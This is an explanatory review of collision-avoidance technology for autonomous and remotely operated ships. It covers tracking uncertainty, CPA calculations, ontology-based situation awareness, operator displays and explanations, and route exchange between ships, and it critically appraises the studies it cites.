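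The team tested the system on 135 minutes of recordings from a voyage near Zhoushan, China, through open water, narrow channels and port areas. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it is limited because the true positions used to check the combined tracks came from a GPS logger on a single ferry, and the team chose different camera-matching settings for each type of water.

Averaging on board can hide a contradiction between sources, just as merging pictures in a shared layer can, and a smooth handover hides the moment when the sources began to differ. Ordinary ship radars have a related weakness. When AIS and radar data match, IMO recommends showing a single symbol with the AIS data by default. If the data later differ enough, the display should show two targets but not raise an alarm. A ship connected to a shared layer should report such a split, because it may be the first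 sign that one source is wrong.

### How close the ships will pass

From a track, the software can calculate when the target will be closest and how far away it will then be. Let r be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship, which is the target's velocity minus own ship's. If both ships hold their course and speed, then:

TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

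To find r·v, multiply the two east components, multiply the two north components and add the results. The vertical bars mean the length of a vector. A negative TCPA means the closest approach has already happened. If the ships have the same velocity, v is zero and TCPA has no value, because the distance between them never changes.

Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots. A target 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of it is heading west at 10 knots. With east first and north second:

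- r = (3, 4)
- v = (−10, 0) − (0, 12) = (−10, −12)
- r·v = −30 − 48 = −78, and |v|² = 100 + 144 = 244
- TCPA = 78/244 = 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes
- r + v·TCPA = (−0.20, 0.16), so DCPA is about 0.26 nautical miles, or 470 metres

The target will cross ahead of own ship and be slightly to port at the closest point. The traditional bearing test also indicates danger, because the target's bearing changes only from 037 to 034 degrees in the first ten minutes while its distance falls from 5 to 2.4 nautical miles. The forward camera in *NavEYE* covers only about 31 degrees on either side of the bow, so it would not show the target until 12 or 13 minutes had passed, when the target would be less than 2 nautical miles away.

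The result is sensitive to small errors in the track:

| Target's motion according to the track | TCPA | DCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Course 270°, 10 knots (correct) | 19 min | 0.26 nautical miles |
| Course 275°, 10 knots | 20 min | 0.43 nautical miles |
| Course 265°, 10 knots | 18 min | 0.08 nautical miles |
| Course 270°, 9.5 knots | 20 min | 0.13 nautical miles |
| Course 270°, 10.5 knots | 19 min | 0.38 nautical miles |
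| Stationary | 20 min | 3.0 nautical miles |

The four small errors are all within IMO's limits after three minutes of tracking. A DCPA of 0.08 nautical miles is about 140 metres, less than the length of many cargo ships. If the track is wrong in both course and speed, the ships could collide.

IMO also limits errors in the target's relative course (the direction of v) to 3 degrees, and in DCPA to 0.3 nautical miles. In *Verification of the accuracy requirements for relative course* (2016), Juszkiewicz simulated 36 variants of head-on and crossing encounters to test whether these two limits are consistent. They were consistent only when the target was within about 5.7 nautical miles. At 12 nautical miles, an error of 3 degrees can change the calculated DCPA by more than 0.6 nautical miles. This applies to radars that derive DCPA from relative course, and Juszkiewicz notes that some may calculate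 it differently.

The target in the example is 5 nautical miles away, where 3 degrees corresponds to 0.26 nautical miles. The true passing distance could therefore range from almost zero to about half a nautical mile. Rule 7 requires ships to assume a risk of collision when in doubt, so the software should not treat 0.26 nautical miles as a reliable margin.

### Keeping the uncertainty with the track

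If a track consists only of a position, course and speed, software that receives it has to treat these numbers as exact. The track should therefore also include the expected error in each number, the correlations between the errors, the time of the last detection and the sensors that contributed. The software can then calculate DCPA for many plausible combinations of course and speed and report a range, or the probability that the ships will pass too close. The expected error should grow as the last detection gets older.

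Recording the source of each measurement helps prevent the same information from being counted twice, which would make a position seem more accurate than it is. If two independent measurements have typical errors of 10 and 20 metres, their weighted average has a typical error of about 9 metres. But if the first is an AIS report and the second is the same report passed on by a VTS, combining them reduces the stated error without adding any information. This could easily happen in a system where ships and shore stations exchange tracks.

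Error margins do not cover every kind of mistake. In the last row of the table, the moving target is misclassified as a fixed object. The calculated DCPA is then 3 nautical miles, and a reasonable margin around it would not include the correct value. The officers of the Helge Ingstad made this kind of mistake. If the software can't yet tell whether an object is a ship or a platform, it should calculate the risk for each possibility. Radar tracking would often settle the question by showing that the object is moving.

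### The Delft knowledge map

Tracks show where ships are going, but not which rules apply or what own ship is trying to do. Song (2025), in *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency*, addresses this with a "knowledge map". It extends a version that Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues presented in *Constructing Knowledge Maps for Situation Awareness of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The map is an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and their relations, from which software can draw inferences. It has four main elements:

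| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A kind of thing | Autonomous ship, surrounding ship, task |
| Instance | One particular thing | Own ship, the westbound target |
| Object property | A relation between two things | Own ship has a planned route |
| Data property | A value attached to a thing | The target's speed is 10 knots |

Song's Algorithm 3-1 begins with task awareness, before any live data arrives. The software creates the map as an XML file, a structured text format, then adds own ship, its tasks, such as the route and destination, and selected COLREGs as if-then rules written in SWRL. It can then follow relations from the ship to its planned route and from the route to its destination. Song's definition of task awareness also includes communications with authorities and surrounding ships, so messages from a VTS or a shared layer would fit naturally in the map.

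The second part of the algorithm is a loop that runs until the ship arrives or collides:

1. Perception: the software takes in own ship's position, speed and heading, the visibility and data on surrounding vessels. From these it calculates DCPA, TCPA and the angles between the ships.
2. Projection: it compares DCPA and TCPA with preset limits to decide whether there is a risk of collision.
3. Comprehension: it adds the new facts to the map and runs Pellet, a program that derives logical conclusions from an ontology. Pellet identifies the type of encounter, the applicable rules, own ship's role and the recommended action.
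4. Planning: the planner uses these conclusions and the ship's tasks to choose the next acceleration. The ship's position is updated, and the loop starts again.

In Endsley's model, comprehension comes before projection. Song reverses the order because the head-on and crossing rules apply only if there is a risk of collision, so the software has to estimate the risk before it can determine which rule applies. This projection is much narrower than Endsley's because it assumes that both ships will continue in a straight line, even if the map contains a route on which own ship is about to turn.

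The description of the risk test is also inconsistent. In the text, the system acts if either DCPA or TCPA falls below its limit, but Algorithm 3-2 requires both. The limits are 3 metres and 10 seconds because Song simulated a small model ship. If they were 0.5 nautical miles and 15 minutes, the version in the text would identify a risk immediately for the two ships in the example above, because their DCPA is 0.26 nautical miles. The algorithm would wait about four minutes, until the ships were 3.9 nautical miles apart. The version in the text would also produce many false alarms. A ship passing at a safe distance would trigger it shortly before the closest approach, and a ship that had already passed would keep triggering it because its TCPA would be negative. IMO's radar standard requires both values to be below their limits before the alarm sounds.

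The map gives the planner the type of encounter, own ship's role, the recommended action (such as a turn to starboard) and the distance at which to act. These constrain the accelerations and turns that the planner considers. For the westbound target, the message would amount to "crossing, give way, turn to starboard". The same items would be easy to send to a shared layer, but the layer could not check them without the underlying tracks.

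Algorithm 3-1 compares single values of DCPA and TCPA with the limits and has no step to handle sensor error. In Song's simulations, the surrounding ships also moved predictably. A real ship would need the tracking methods described above to supply the map with reliable facts.

### Ontology or ordinary code

Song argues that existing systems mostly rely on fixed rules in procedural code, which work poorly with several vessels or in unusual circumstances, and that an ontology is easier to extend and adapt. This is plausible for knowledge about types of vessel and their priorities. If a programmer defines trawlers as a kind of fishing vessel in the ontology, every rule about fishing vessels then applies to them. In badly organised procedural code, the same change might require edits in many places. A reasoner can also list the facts and rules behind a conclusion, which would help an operator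 check it.

But the thesis doesn't test this argument directly. Song compares the planner that uses the knowledge map with a basic planner that has no collision rules, which shows the effect of adding rules but not the advantage of storing them in an ontology. A fair test would give the same rules to a well-written procedural program, then compare the two programs' decisions, their speed and the work needed to add another rule.

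Ontologies also have drawbacks when the situation changes every second. A standard reasoner can add conclusions but does not withdraw them by itself, so other software has to remove "risk of collision" once the target has passed. It also treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. This is prudent when a radar has detected nothing in fog, but it complicates rules that apply only when some other condition is absent. A standard ontology has no natural way to represent a DCPA that may be anywhere between zero and half a nautical mile. Reasoning time can also increase steeply as the map grows, while a collision-avoidance system has to finish before a deadline.

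Song's system already uses both ordinary code and an ontology. Ordinary code calculates the angles, DCPA and TCPA, and Algorithm 3-2 is a series of fixed if-then steps. This division is sensible because numerical software is better at tracking and uncertainty, while the ontology can hold tasks, types of vessel and roles. For a ship working alone, ordinary code could probably do all of this just as well. The ontology becomes more attractive when ships, remote operations centres and a VTS have to exchange their pictures, because they all need the same definitions of terms such as "fishing vessel" and "give way".

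## Building the operator's picture ashore

A ship's software stores its picture as tracks and facts that a shared layer can read, but people ashore form theirs from screens, radio calls and experience, and much of it stays in their heads. VTS operators and remote operators watch different things, so a designer has to know what each can contribute and what mistakes each is likely to make.

### The whole area or one ship

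A VTS operator sees the traffic of a whole area, including ships hidden from each other by a headland. The operator also hears about departures and planned routes before they show on radar. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Swedish operators emphasised how much their routine work relies on voices on the VHF radio and on knowing how traffic normally moves in their area. Little of this knowledge is available aboard a single ship.

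By comparison, the VTS operator knows little about each ship. Praetorius and colleagues describe an accident near Gothenburg in July 2009. The crew of the chemical tanker Maria M told the VTS that they would enter its area in about half an hour. The operator later noticed an echo moving oddly and plotted it, but the echo had no AIS data, and the operator took it for a fishing vessel. About 30 minutes after that, the crew reported that the tanker had run aground outside the area. As at Fedje, the operator knew of an announced ship and an unexplained echo but did not connect them. If the operator had labelled the echo "fishing vessel" in the system, software could have checked that label against the list of expected arrivals.

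A remote operator knows one ship's route, its next manoeuvre and the state of its machinery, but has lost the physical contact that a crew takes for granted. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mostly in Nordic ferry services. Engineers described detecting faults by an odd sound or smell before any alarm went off. Navigators on board feel the ship's motion, judge angles by eye and pick up informal signals from nearby vessels. Ashore, sensors and screens have to replace all of this, which makes operators more dependent on the technology, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*.

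The remote operator contributes judgement that the ship's software lacks. The navigators Man and Persson interviewed argued that collision-avoidance systems cannot yet interpret ambiguous traffic the way an experienced mariner does. A person can also radio another ship's crew to ask what they intend to do.

### Several ships and little time

Remote operation saves the most money when one crew ashore looks after several ships. One operator in Man and Persson's study envisaged two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six ships. Mariners and experts in the study worried about the "carryover effect", in which someone applies what is true of one ship to another. For example, a person who has just been watching a stand-on ship might turn to the next screen and still expect other traffic to keep clear.

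Alarms add to the operator's load. Engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of its alarms were false, mainly because of failing battery sensors. One remote centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation. At another, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet whenever a critical event on one ship occupies the main operator. Participants doubted this arrangement would work with many more ships.

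Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes how developers in the SEAMLESS project plan to handle the problem. In normal operation, the screens show only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship needs help, the screens switch to a full overview of it, and if several need help at once, another crew takes over some of the ships. This is the developers' account of their design, and it includes no test results. The second crew would start with no picture of a ship already in difficulty, which would make the MASS Code's conditions for a handover hard to meet.

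Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested some of these conditions with 32 people in a simulator. Each person intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to notice the event and take control unprompted. The researchers varied five factors:

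| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

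Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. If the groups were balanced, each row of the table compares about 16 people with 16 others. That is a reasonable basis for estimating each factor's separate effect, but it reveals little about particular combinations, such as three ships and only 20 seconds, which operators at a remote centre would fear most. Boredom had a small effect, but this may not hold on a real watch, which commonly lasts four hours.

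Even the longer time window was shorter than the 103 seconds that remained at Fedje after the operator saw the danger. Software can often call in the operator much earlier. In the crossing example in the previous section, the ships were still five nautical miles apart 19 minutes before their closest approach. Zhang and colleagues found that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, so an early call would help most in those situations.

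### Showing what the system perceives and plans

An operator will miss the software's errors by trusting it too much and interrupt safe manoeuvres by trusting it too little. Man and Persson found both problems. They heard of automatic systems that had changed mode without an alarm during a critical approach, leaving the crew to react afterwards. Some navigators doubted that remote operation would work because they had seen unreliable charging equipment and alarms. Several participants blamed misplaced trust on systems that did not show what they were doing, why, or what they would do next.

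*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) draws on Endsley's work to distinguish two remedies available to designers, transparency and explainability. Transparency means showing what the system perceives and what it is doing, while explainability means giving the objectives and reasoning behind its actions. In practice the two overlap, and some researchers use "transparency" for both.

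In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe (2024) prepared an experiment on transparency by reviewing 17 articles, then observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. Van de Merwe then adapted a model of human information processing to collision avoidance and gave each stage its own layer of information on the display. Five navigators helped develop the displays, which let a supervisor follow the system's reasoning from its analysis of the traffic to its planned action.

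In the experiment, 34 navigators evaluated the design. Transparency affected their situational awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. A summary of the thesis, the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), reports that transparency improved operators' understanding and awareness of the system. The workload result matters because the usual objection to richer displays is that they overload people. But with 34 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in workload.

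Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found more mixed results when they tested layers of labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decisions. Passivity is a serious drawback in a job that consists of catching errors, and a display that makes the system's plan easy to follow may also make operators more likely to accept it.

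VTS operators need a different kind of display because they watch many ships whose plans they do not control. Praetorius and colleagues tested a digital assistant in a simulator with four Swedish operators who had 6 to 18 years in the job. A researcher secretly triggered the assistant's messages, a common way to test software before it is built. The messages reported events such as a lost AIS signal, a ship heading for shallow water or a dragging anchor. Some included an offer to contact the ship for the operator.

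The operators found the messages relevant and short, and thought they could help when time was scarce. But they did not always agree with the suggested solutions or understand what information these were based on. The timing was also poor. While one operator was dealing with a ship that was dragging its anchor, the assistant displayed a message that the operator had not looked at another area for 20 minutes. Because the messages appeared on a separate part of the display, reading them drew attention away from the traffic. The operators suggested placing each message beside the ship it concerned.

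They objected most firmly to sending urgent warnings through the assistant. "How do you know that someone has understood?" one of them asked. A crew member can press a button to acknowledge a text without understanding it, whereas confusion is often audible over the radio. Voice communication also has limits, as the radio exchange before the Helge Ingstad collision showed.

### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparison

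Showing a planned turn on a chart does not explain why the system chose it over slowing down or turning the other way. Jose and colleagues built an interface that gives contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. The method relies on social science research indicating that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

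The interface works with an existing planner, which simulates a set of candidate manoeuvres. Each candidate adds a constant change of course and speed to what the autopilot is doing, and the change may be zero. The planner predicts how the ships would then move, gives each candidate seven costs and proposes the one with the lowest total. The ship follows that manoeuvre for five seconds before the planner runs again. For a situation S and a candidate manoeuvre τ, the total cost is simply the sum:

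φ(S, τ) = f₁(S, τ) + f₂(S, τ) + … + f₇(S, τ)

The westbound target from the previous section can serve as an example. Own ship must give way, and if it holds its course, the ships will pass 0.26 nautical miles apart. An immediate 30-degree turn to starboard at the same speed would increase this to 1.7 miles, with own ship passing behind the target. The same turn to port would give 1.4 miles, but own ship would cross ahead of the target, which Rule 15 tells it to avoid if it can. The distances follow from the formula for DCPA, while the costs below are invented to show the method:

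| Cost | Turn to starboard (proposed) | Original route | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision with moving vessels | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Transition between behaviours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure from the autopilot's speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure from the autopilot's course | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Change from the previous speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from the previous course | 6 | 0 | 6 |
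| Total | 17 | 100 | 59 |

The interface always compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and one other manoeuvre. For the latter, someone specifies a type, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a track closer to the original route, and the software picks the best-scoring candidate of that type. In the study, the researchers chose the type for each scenario.

Listing all seven costs would overload the operator, so the software mentions only one for each comparison. It first discards every cost on which the proposal is no better than the alternative. From the rest, it selects the cost with the largest difference:

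f(S, alternative) − f(S, proposal)

Compared with the original route, the starboard turn reduces the collision-risk penalty by 58 points and the COLREGs penalty by 40, so the explanation concerns collision risk. Compared with the port turn, it reduces them by 2 and 40, so the explanation concerns the COLREGs. The bare numbers would mean little to a navigator, so the software converts the selected penalty into a familiar measure and inserts it into a prepared sentence. The operator would learn that the starboard turn gives a passing distance of 1.7 miles instead of 0.26, and that a turn to port would conflict with Rule 15.

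The selection rule gives short answers taken directly from the planner's calculation rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. But it leaves out the proposal's disadvantages. In the example, the operator would not learn that the starboard turn is penalised 15 points more than the original route for changing course. The comparison also can't favour the alternative overall, because the planner has already picked the candidate with the lowest total.

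The stated reason also depends on how the engineers weighted the penalties. If the penalty for breaching the COLREGs were 70 points instead of 40, the stated reason for leaving the original route would be a rule instead of the passing distance, even though nothing at sea had changed. The stated reason is only the one that counted most in the planner's calculation, but an operator might reasonably take it for the most important one in the situation.

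A more serious limitation is that the operator may receive no explanation when the system misses a danger. The software generates an explanation when the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. It simulates the next few minutes so that the operator receives the explanation before the manoeuvre begins. If the system mistook the westbound ship for a fixed platform, it might propose no manoeuvre, and the operator would receive neither an explanation nor a prompt.

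### What four officers can show

Jose and colleagues tested the interface with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four simulated encounters on video, studied the proposed manoeuvre and the explanations, and decided whether to accept it or take control. They could pause and rewind, so the study didn't test how fast they reacted. Own ship was an agile eight-metre boat in calm water. The other vessels travelled in straight lines, and the system was given their exact positions.

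All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two trials, each of which involved one other vessel. In the third, own ship met two vessels head-on, and three of the four officers declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break a COLREG rule. One participant said the comparison with an alternative had made the proposal easier to accept in this trial. In the last trial, own ship had to give way to one crossing vessel and stand on for another, a combination that the COLREGs do not resolve. Three officers accepted and one declined.

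Afterwards, the officers rated the explanations on scales from 0 to 10. They generally found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. The interface lacked the electronic chart tools, radar plotting and camera images that navigators are used to.

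The ratings for reacting quickly were less favourable, which Jose and colleagues interpret as a sign of extra workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could reduce reaction times when several ships were involved. These comments are compatible, but they are opinions, and the study did not measure workload or reaction times.

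Four officers can reveal a problem with a design. The third trial clearly did so, because a planner that assumes the other vessels will hold their course cannot take a radio call into account. But four are too few to show how common a reaction is. Even if all four give the same answer, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of officers who would agree runs from about 40% to 100%. If three of the four agree, it runs from about 19% to 99%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but these officers were invited.

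The study had no control group supervising the same encounters without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions. Perfect knowledge of the target positions also removed the errors a supervisor most needs to catch. Jose and colleagues add that some of the approval may have come from the novelty of the interface. They recommend larger trials that compare different kinds of explanation in realistic simulators or remote operations centres.

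### What seafarers think of such advice

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), a larger survey, points in a similar direction. It collected 66 complete responses between December 2025 and April 2026, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch. The other respondents included pilots and students. Respondents first assessed two encounters from still images, one straightforward and one in dense traffic with a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. They then saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant", which showed its decision and how much speed and rudder had contributed to it.

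Respondents mostly disagreed with statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the two encounters, or by age or experience at sea. They found the output easy to understand, yet most said it had not changed what they intended to do.

The respondents had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant was always right and they had generally assessed the encounters correctly already. The survey therefore can't show whether such advice would correct a confident mistake like that of the frigate's officers, or whether people would notice bad advice. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations on trust, because the respondents rated their trust only after seeing them.

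In written comments, some respondents said the assistant would give young officers confidence and save time. Others feared that these officers would stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. Respondents also pointed out that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would produce wrong advice, and doubted that the assistant could handle a sequence of linked encounters. Loss of skill would be a particular problem in a remote centre, where operators are needed mainly to judge situations that the software cannot.

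### What to show, and when

The evidence favours a permanent display of the vessels the system has detected, how it has classified them, and the predicted paths of those vessels and its own ship. Navigators in Madsen and colleagues' study preferred this kind of projection, and van de Merwe found no increase in workload from transparency. The display should include objects that the system has assessed as harmless, because an operator can notice that an object classified as a platform has a tanker's AIS signal only if the display shows that classification.

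Contrastive explanations are better given when the operator asks for them, because in a simple crossing the planned track usually makes the reason obvious. Three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study also wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system could propose the first alternative. Asking also requires the operator to think of another manoeuvre, which may counteract the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed. But it takes time, and an operator with 20 seconds to act will not use a menu, so an urgent handover should come with one short reason already on the screen.

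A designer could also show explanations automatically only in complex encounters, where the officers thought them most useful. The software would need a test of complexity, such as the number of ships with a risk of collision or a small difference in score between the best two manoeuvres. Either test would fail if the system had overlooked a ship. Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the display to estimates of the operator's state, so that a tired or overloaded person sees less. This remains a proposal, and it risks hiding something important from a person who is already struggling.

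The system should report contradictions between sources without being asked, because an operator who is confident in a wrong picture has no reason to ask. A VTS display should show a warning beside a ship when its radar and AIS data conflict, and should hold routine reminders until the operator has dealt with anything urgent.

The same screens could collect the operator's picture for the shared layer. When three officers declined the manoeuvre in the third trial, a bare "decline" would have given other ships almost no information. Selecting an option such as "calling both vessels first" or drawing a preferred track on the chart would have recorded the officers' intentions as data and taken only a few seconds.

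## Sharing positions and intended routes

Other ships can use the preferred track an operator has drawn on a chart only if they receive it in a form their software can read. Ships already broadcast their positions, but few can send a planned route to another ship. Crews usually share what they believe about another vessel by voice, if at all.

| Content | Example | Main carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Where a ship is | "Position as given, course 270°, 10 knots" | AIS |
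| Where it intends to go | "Turning north at the next waypoint" | Route exchange, still being introduced |
| What its crew or software believes about others | "The lights ahead are a platform" | Voice radio |

A receiver can check a ship's reported position by radar within minutes, but can't confirm its intended route until the ship follows it or turns away from it. If the ship also shares a belief about another vessel, the receiver can test that belief only by comparing it with other pictures of the same vessel. The crew of the Helge Ingstad telephoned their route to the vessel traffic service (VTS) but transmitted no position, and they revealed their belief about the tanker only when the officer mentioned a "platform" on the radio.

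### AIS and its successor

The International Telecommunication Union's technical standard for AIS bases the reporting interval on a ship's speed. A large ship on a steady course sends its position every 10 seconds at up to 14 knots, every 6 seconds between 14 and 23 knots, and every 2 seconds above that. Below 23 knots it reports about three times as often while turning. At anchor it reports every three minutes. Many small craft carry simpler equipment that reports every 30 seconds under way. A boat at 10 knots covers about 150 metres in that time.

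AIS also transmits a destination that the crew types in, but the name of a port does not show where the ship will turn. IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) will allow ships to carry the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) instead of AIS from 1 January 2028, unless enough governments object before July 2027. Either system must automatically send the ship's identity, type, movement, navigational status and other safety-related information. Crews must keep whichever system they carry running at all times, except where international agreements, rules or standards protect navigational information.

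According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), VDES has four components: AIS, a channel for application-specific messages, a data link to other ships and shore stations, and a satellite data link. These could carry routes as well as positions, but the amended rule does not specifically require a ship to send its route. Carrying VDES is also voluntary, so for years an autonomous ship will meet some vessels with VDES, some with only AIS and some with neither.

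### A common format for routes

Two chart systems can exchange a route only if both interpret the file the same way. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard format, S-421, specifies the content and structure of a route plan and how a chart system displays it (IEC, 2021). The standard excludes data from monitoring and logging a vessel, so the receiver needs AIS or radar to see whether the ship is following the plan.

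IHO's *Information about S-421 Route Plan Exchange*, written while the format was still in draft, lists the format's planned uses. Ships could send routes to each other or to the shore, a VTS could check a route for safety, and ports could coordinate arrival times. It also warns that products may not work together even after the format is published, because manufacturers may interpret the optional fields differently. IEC moved a second edition of the format to its next drafting stage in June 2026.

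The timing of an intended route matters as much as its path. A ship that plans to cover 5 nautical miles at 10 knots expects to take 30 minutes. If it makes only 9 knots, it will still be half a nautical mile short after 30 minutes, which could decide whether it passes ahead of or behind another ship.

The equipment and procedures for sharing routes are not yet fully in place. DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* (2026) reports that chart displays installed from 2029 must meet a revised standard, while those installed between 2026 and 2029 may meet either the old standard or the new one. Lloyd's Register's *NCSR 13 summary report* adds that an IMO sub-committee has finished draft guidance on route exchange, with approval expected in December 2026. In *SECOM Terminal & S‑100 Route Exchange*, Raymarine, an equipment maker with a commercial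 interest in the subject, describes route exchange as close to practical use in 2026 and expects the other services planned for the same equipment to need trials first.

Researchers had already tried route exchange with crews in the Sea Traffic Management projects, which the European Union helped to fund. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) draws on these trials and two other projects, which together involved 65 bridge officers and 16 VTS operators. One study compared contacts between ships and shore using VHF radio alone and with the new services added. Another examined how exchanged routes affected officers' decisions, trust and safety. Across the three projects, participants thought decision support would change their work, but not necessarily in the ways its designers expected.

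Officers usually plan a route before departure and leave it whenever traffic requires, a difficulty reflected in the opening of the route study's title, "Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?" An officer on a give-way ship who sees that the other ship's route turns away ahead may be tempted to wait for that turn. But Rule 17 requires the stand-on ship to hold its course and speed, whatever its route file contains, and the give-way ship must still act early.

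### How ships negotiate with exchanged plans

As Tran, Johansen and Negenborn explain, collision-avoidance software conventionally predicts other ships' paths from its own sensors and AIS. In collaborative collision avoidance, ships exchange their plans and adjust them together. The method from Tran and colleagues, introduced earlier as an example of direct coordination, works as follows:

1. Each ship checks its planned path for a risk of collision.
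2. It determines from the traffic rules which ship has priority in each pair, and keeps these priorities fixed during the negotiation.
3. It calculates a path for itself and one for each neighbour, seeking the set with the lowest total cost. The costs cover collision risk, changes of course and speed, and departures from the rules.
4. It sends the whole set of paths to the other ships.
5. It averages the latest sets from all the ships, then recalculates its own set with a penalty for differing from the average.
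6. After a fixed number of rounds, it carries out the first part of its own path and starts again.

For a moment k steps ahead, the collision risk between two ships is:

R = K/√(1 + ck) · exp(−Δx²/a) · exp(−Δy²/b)

Here Δx and Δy are the distances between the ships along and across own ship's planned path. K sets the overall weight of the risk, c reduces the weight of moments further in the future, and a and b set the size and shape of the area to keep clear. The risk is highest when both distances are zero and falls quickly as either one grows. The researchers chose a and b by trial and error, so the formula gives a score for comparing paths, not a probability of collision.

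The software accounts for priority by applying a penalty when it proposes that another ship turn. The penalty is the square of the proposed turn in radians, multiplied by 0.12 if the other ship must give way, 1 if neither has priority, and 1,000,000 if own ship must give way. For a 10-degree turn, the penalty is about 0.004 per step in the first case and 30,000 in the last, so a give-way ship will almost always change its own path. The software also cannot propose that another ship turn to port.

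Each message contains paths for all the ships, so it shows what the sender expects or wants the others to do. This can expose a disagreement about who will turn. The method can reconcile different plans, but it assumes that all participants have the same information about the traffic, so it can't reconcile different beliefs about that traffic.

The priorities come from Dutch inland rules, which favour a ship on the starboard side of the fairway over one that is not. A version for the open sea would need to use the COLREGs in step 2 instead.

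Tran and colleagues tested the asynchronous version, in which ships do not wait for each other, with three uncrewed craft in a harbour in Trondheim. The craft were two metres long, communicated over 4G and updated their plans every five seconds. They stayed more than the required four metres apart in every encounter. When the rules gave a clear order of priority among the three, two of the craft passed about 15 metres apart. When both had stand-on priority and had to negotiate, they acted later and passed about 10 metres apart. Strong wind pushed one craft off the path it had sent to the others, and the give-way craft had to make a larger turn.

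The harbour tests show that the method can run on small computers over an ordinary mobile connection. They reveal less about large ships, which take much longer to turn and stop. In a simulation with six ships, where each update had a 5% chance of failing to reach the other ships, calculations took longer and safety margins shrank.

### When one ship does not take part

The method requires a link between every pair of participants. A ship that has not joined cannot adjust its plan in the negotiation, so the others must predict its path, and they may all use the same wrong prediction.

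Tran and colleagues expect that a crewed ship could take part in a limited way, sharing its own path but not a set of paths for everyone else. They suggest that software could estimate the missing paths from the shared path and the surrounding traffic, but they have not developed a full solution. Mahipala and colleagues address the same gap with their probabilistic model of a crewed ship's response, noting that traditional ships lack the computing equipment to run the negotiation themselves. Akdağ and colleagues say the gaps in the field include ships that do not cooperate, cybersecurity, and assumptions about what communication systems can do.

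Crews also respond to what they see. If two autonomous ships agree to turn to make room for a ferry that isn't communicating with them, the ferry's officer may turn too, and the ships' plan will be out of date. The autonomous ships should keep checking whether the ferry is following its predicted path and renegotiate as soon as it deviates.

### Learning intentions from past encounters

When a ship does not share its route, software can estimate its intentions from how similar ships have behaved. Song developed such a method in the 2025 thesis that also contains the knowledge map, using AIS reports from the Rotterdam port area during the first two weeks of October 2023.

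A program cleaned the data, divided it into continuous tracks and found 1,587 pairs of tracks that passed through the same small area and overlapped in time. Song used ten quantities to describe each encounter: both ships' speeds, accelerations and rates of turn, two angles between them, DCPA and TCPA.

An LSTM autoencoder then compressed each encounter. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a neural network for sequences that can retain information from earlier steps. The first half of the autoencoder reduces the sequence to a short list of numbers, and the second half tries to rebuild the original from that list. For N encounters, training minimises the average squared difference between each original x and its reconstruction x̂:

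Loss = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

A low loss means that the short list has kept most of the information. In Song's test, the reconstructions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the data. A standard grouping method, K-means, then sorted the compressed encounters into four "preferences":

- keeping a low speed and a nearly straight course
- speeding up to get through the encounter
- adjusting speed and course gradually
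- making large changes of speed and course near the closest point

Song's choice of four groups was partly a judgement. Two groups scored best on one of the three measures Song consulted, and another measure did not peak at four. The group labels also imply more about collision avoidance than the data support. The average DCPA was about 2.5 nautical miles in two of the groups and larger in the others. In the third group listed, TCPA was mostly negative, so the ships had usually already passed their closest point. Many of these ships may simply have been following the channel or leaving port.

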